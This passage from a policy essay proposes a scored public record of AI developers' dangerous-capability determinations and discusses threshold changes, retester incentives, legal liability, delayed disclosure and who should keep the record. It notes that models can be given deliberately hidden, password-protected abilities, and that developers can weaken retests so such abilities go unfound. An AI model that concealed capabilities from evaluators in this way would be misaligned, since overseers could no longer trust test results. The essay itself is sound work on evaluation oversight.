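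Developers need to be able to correct a bad threshold. Mowshowitz accepts this, but wants much stronger grounds for loosening a rule when a model is about to cross it. The record could allow such changes and still show their effect. For a year after any change, the developer would judge each model under both the old and the new wording and give a probability for each. If it gave a model an 80% chance of having reached the old threshold and a 5% chance of having reached the new one, readers would know that the model was judged below the threshold because the wording had changed.

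This would double the number of entries for a year. One retest could often resolve both entries, but not when the two wordings require different tests. The approach might also discourage a developer from improving a threshold that everyone agrees is poor, so the year should be a fixed limit.

### Weak retests

A developer can protect its record by making sure retests fail to find dangerous capabilities. It could give retesters little computing power, refuse to let outsiders train the model further, or choose retesters who want to be invited back. Evaluators have a similar incentive when they retest models they called safe. So no organisation should decide whether its own determinations were correct.

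The spending minimum in each entry only partly solves the problem, because a team can spend $400,000 badly. The keeper could check retesters by giving them some models with a known hidden ability, like the password-protected models in *The Elicitation Game*. If a team found the ability in only three of ten such models, its failure to find anything in a developer's model would be weak evidence that nothing was there. Preparing these models takes time, and a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that ordinary testing missed.

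Paying retesters a bounty for each proven miss would also encourage effort, but relying on bounties alone would be expensive. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having reached the threshold, and a retest would detect this 80% of the time. The team then has a 4% chance of earning the bounty, so the bounty would have to be $10 million just to cover an average retest cost of $400,000. A fixed fee with a smaller bonus is more realistic. Because the bonus also rewards teams for exaggerating a success, an independent panel has to confirm each claimed miss.

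A developer's competitors already have a reason to find its misses and can retest any public model at their own expense. Panels should accept their evidence if others can reproduce it, but shouldn't treat competitors' silence as evidence that they retested a model and found no miss.

### Legal exposure

An honest entry could be used against the company that wrote it. In the entry by the fictional company Tarn Labs, one of four reviewers gave the company's model a 15% chance of having reached the hacking threshold. If criminals later used the model to break into a hospital network, the hospital's lawyers could cite that estimate as evidence that Tarn knew about the danger. The estimate might never have come to light without the entry, so Tarn's lawyers would have a reason to discourage reviewers from writing down their doubts.

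Sealing the entry would delay publication, but a court could still order Tarn to hand over the text. Keeping the numbers internal doesn't solve the problem either. The Canadian analysts' numbers were not included in their finished reports, which may have made it easier to be candid, but the officials who read those reports could not see the numbers.

A better safeguard would be a law that distinguishes honest forecasts from careless ones. Jankowitsch and colleagues describe a similar distinction in Dodd-Frank, which lets investors sue a credit rating agency that "knowingly or recklessly" failed to investigate properly. Such a law for capability determinations could prevent courts from treating a stated probability as proof of fault. Developers would remain liable for lying, hiding test results or failing to investigate.

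Such a law would deprive people harmed by a model of some useful evidence. Legislators would also have to pass it in every country where a developer might be sued. Until then, developers will probably be more willing to record a probability for a narrow test than for a broad danger to the public.

### Publishing a dangerous capability

Criminals can learn which model to use from a ruling that a model has reached a threshold. In Tarn's example, they would also learn that a team with $300,000 could get the model to take over networks. The danger is greatest when the developer has published the model's weights and so can't recall them.

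The keeper should tell the developer about the ruling first and withhold the elicitation method from the public. It could then delay publishing the ruling, as rating agencies do with their rating histories, to give the developer time to restrict the model or improve its safeguards. A panel with access to the evidence would confirm that the ruling was correct.

If the keeper delayed only the "reached" rulings, however, anyone who saw a deadline pass without a ruling could guess that the model was dangerous. The keeper should therefore delay every ruling in a sensitive field by the same period, such as six months. For a model whose weights are public, even that delay may be too short, and the keeper might instead publish only the developer's total number of misses in that field, without naming the models.

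These precautions make the record less useful, because the public would learn about a miss later and outside researchers couldn't reproduce the result. A developer could also exaggerate the danger to keep an embarrassing ruling secret, so the record's keeper, not the developer, should decide what to withhold.

### Who should keep the record?

No single organisation has the access, independence and legal power to do the whole job.

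| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It has all the models and test logs | It can leave out or reinterpret its own misses | Rating agencies publish their own histories, which are hard to compare |
| Evaluator | It understands the tests | It may be grading its own calls and needs developers' cooperation | Rating agencies depend on the borrowers they judge |
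| Industry body | It can set one format for many companies | It can't easily punish its members | Journals listed as endorsing CONSORT rejected most corrections |
| Government | It can require entries and impose fines | It may not enforce its rules | The FDA found no results for 29.6% of trials very likely required to report them |

A developer can start keeping a record sooner than anyone else, and even an internal record would help its staff. The Canadian study shows that an organisation's internal forecasts can be scored credibly if outsiders rule on the outcomes. But readers couldn't be sure that a developer's public record was complete.

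An industry body would help its members agree on the format, but it would be weaker at enforcement because they could leave or ignore the rules. When COMPare complained that the *New England Journal of Medicine* was not following the CONSORT trial-reporting guidelines, the journal replied that it had never required authors to follow them.

A government body is the best choice to keep the entries and enforce deadlines, with independent evaluators doing the retests. The European Union's AI Office is a plausible host, since it already receives safety reports from companies that have signed the Code of Practice. But a government may want to use the models itself, including for military purposes, and might prefer to hide what they can do. Evaluators and universities should hold copies of the hashes so that nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed.

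This arrangement would need a law, a budget and staff with rare skills, and one government couldn't compel every foreign developer to take part. A non-profit could run a voluntary version first. It should publish the names of companies that decline to join, because otherwise readers might mistake a record of the most confident developers for a record of the whole industry.

### The case against the scheme

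The best argument against a scored record is that it would take scarce experts away from testing new models to grade old ones. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and judges each against three thresholds. It would need 20 months to make 20 calls, and with one-year deadlines the last would resolve after 32 months. By then, both the models and the tests would have changed. If the calls were as closely correlated as in the earlier example, they would provide only as much information as about seven independent calls. Retesting all 20 at $400,000 each would cost $8 million, and many of the models might no longer be in use.

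The record would also give the least information about the rarest and worst dangers. One developer's determinations won't establish whether a stated 1% probability is really 1% or 3%. A company could still advertise a clean record that proved almost nothing.

Much of this objection is correct, and it rules out retesting every model or relying on one developer's score. It is a much weaker objection to writing the entries. Recording a probability takes little time once the developer has finished its assessment, and nobody can honestly reconstruct it later. If the developer saves a copy of the model, the record's keeper can decide afterwards which calls are worth retesting. In the Canadian study, too, the analysts wrote their forecasts as part of their normal work and the researchers scored them later.

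Evaluators could also get some answers quickly by predicting the model's score on every task before each retest. A retest with 20 tasks would produce 20 forecasts that could be checked within weeks, although the forecasts would be correlated and good calibration on them might not carry over to the threshold itself. The results would also let evaluators compare methods. Tetlock and Mellers' group won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which researchers could use randomised experiments to test whether training, teamwork and accountability improved accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers argue that keeping score this way can help analysts become more accurate, whereas blame only changes how readily they raise an alarm.

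Retesting takes some effort away from testing new models, but it also supports safety testing because it can help show how often testers overlook abilities. The more often they do, the less a failed test proves about a new model. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal that rate, because they could all overlook the same ability. A keeper could reserve a tenth of the evaluation budget for retests and leave the rest for new models.
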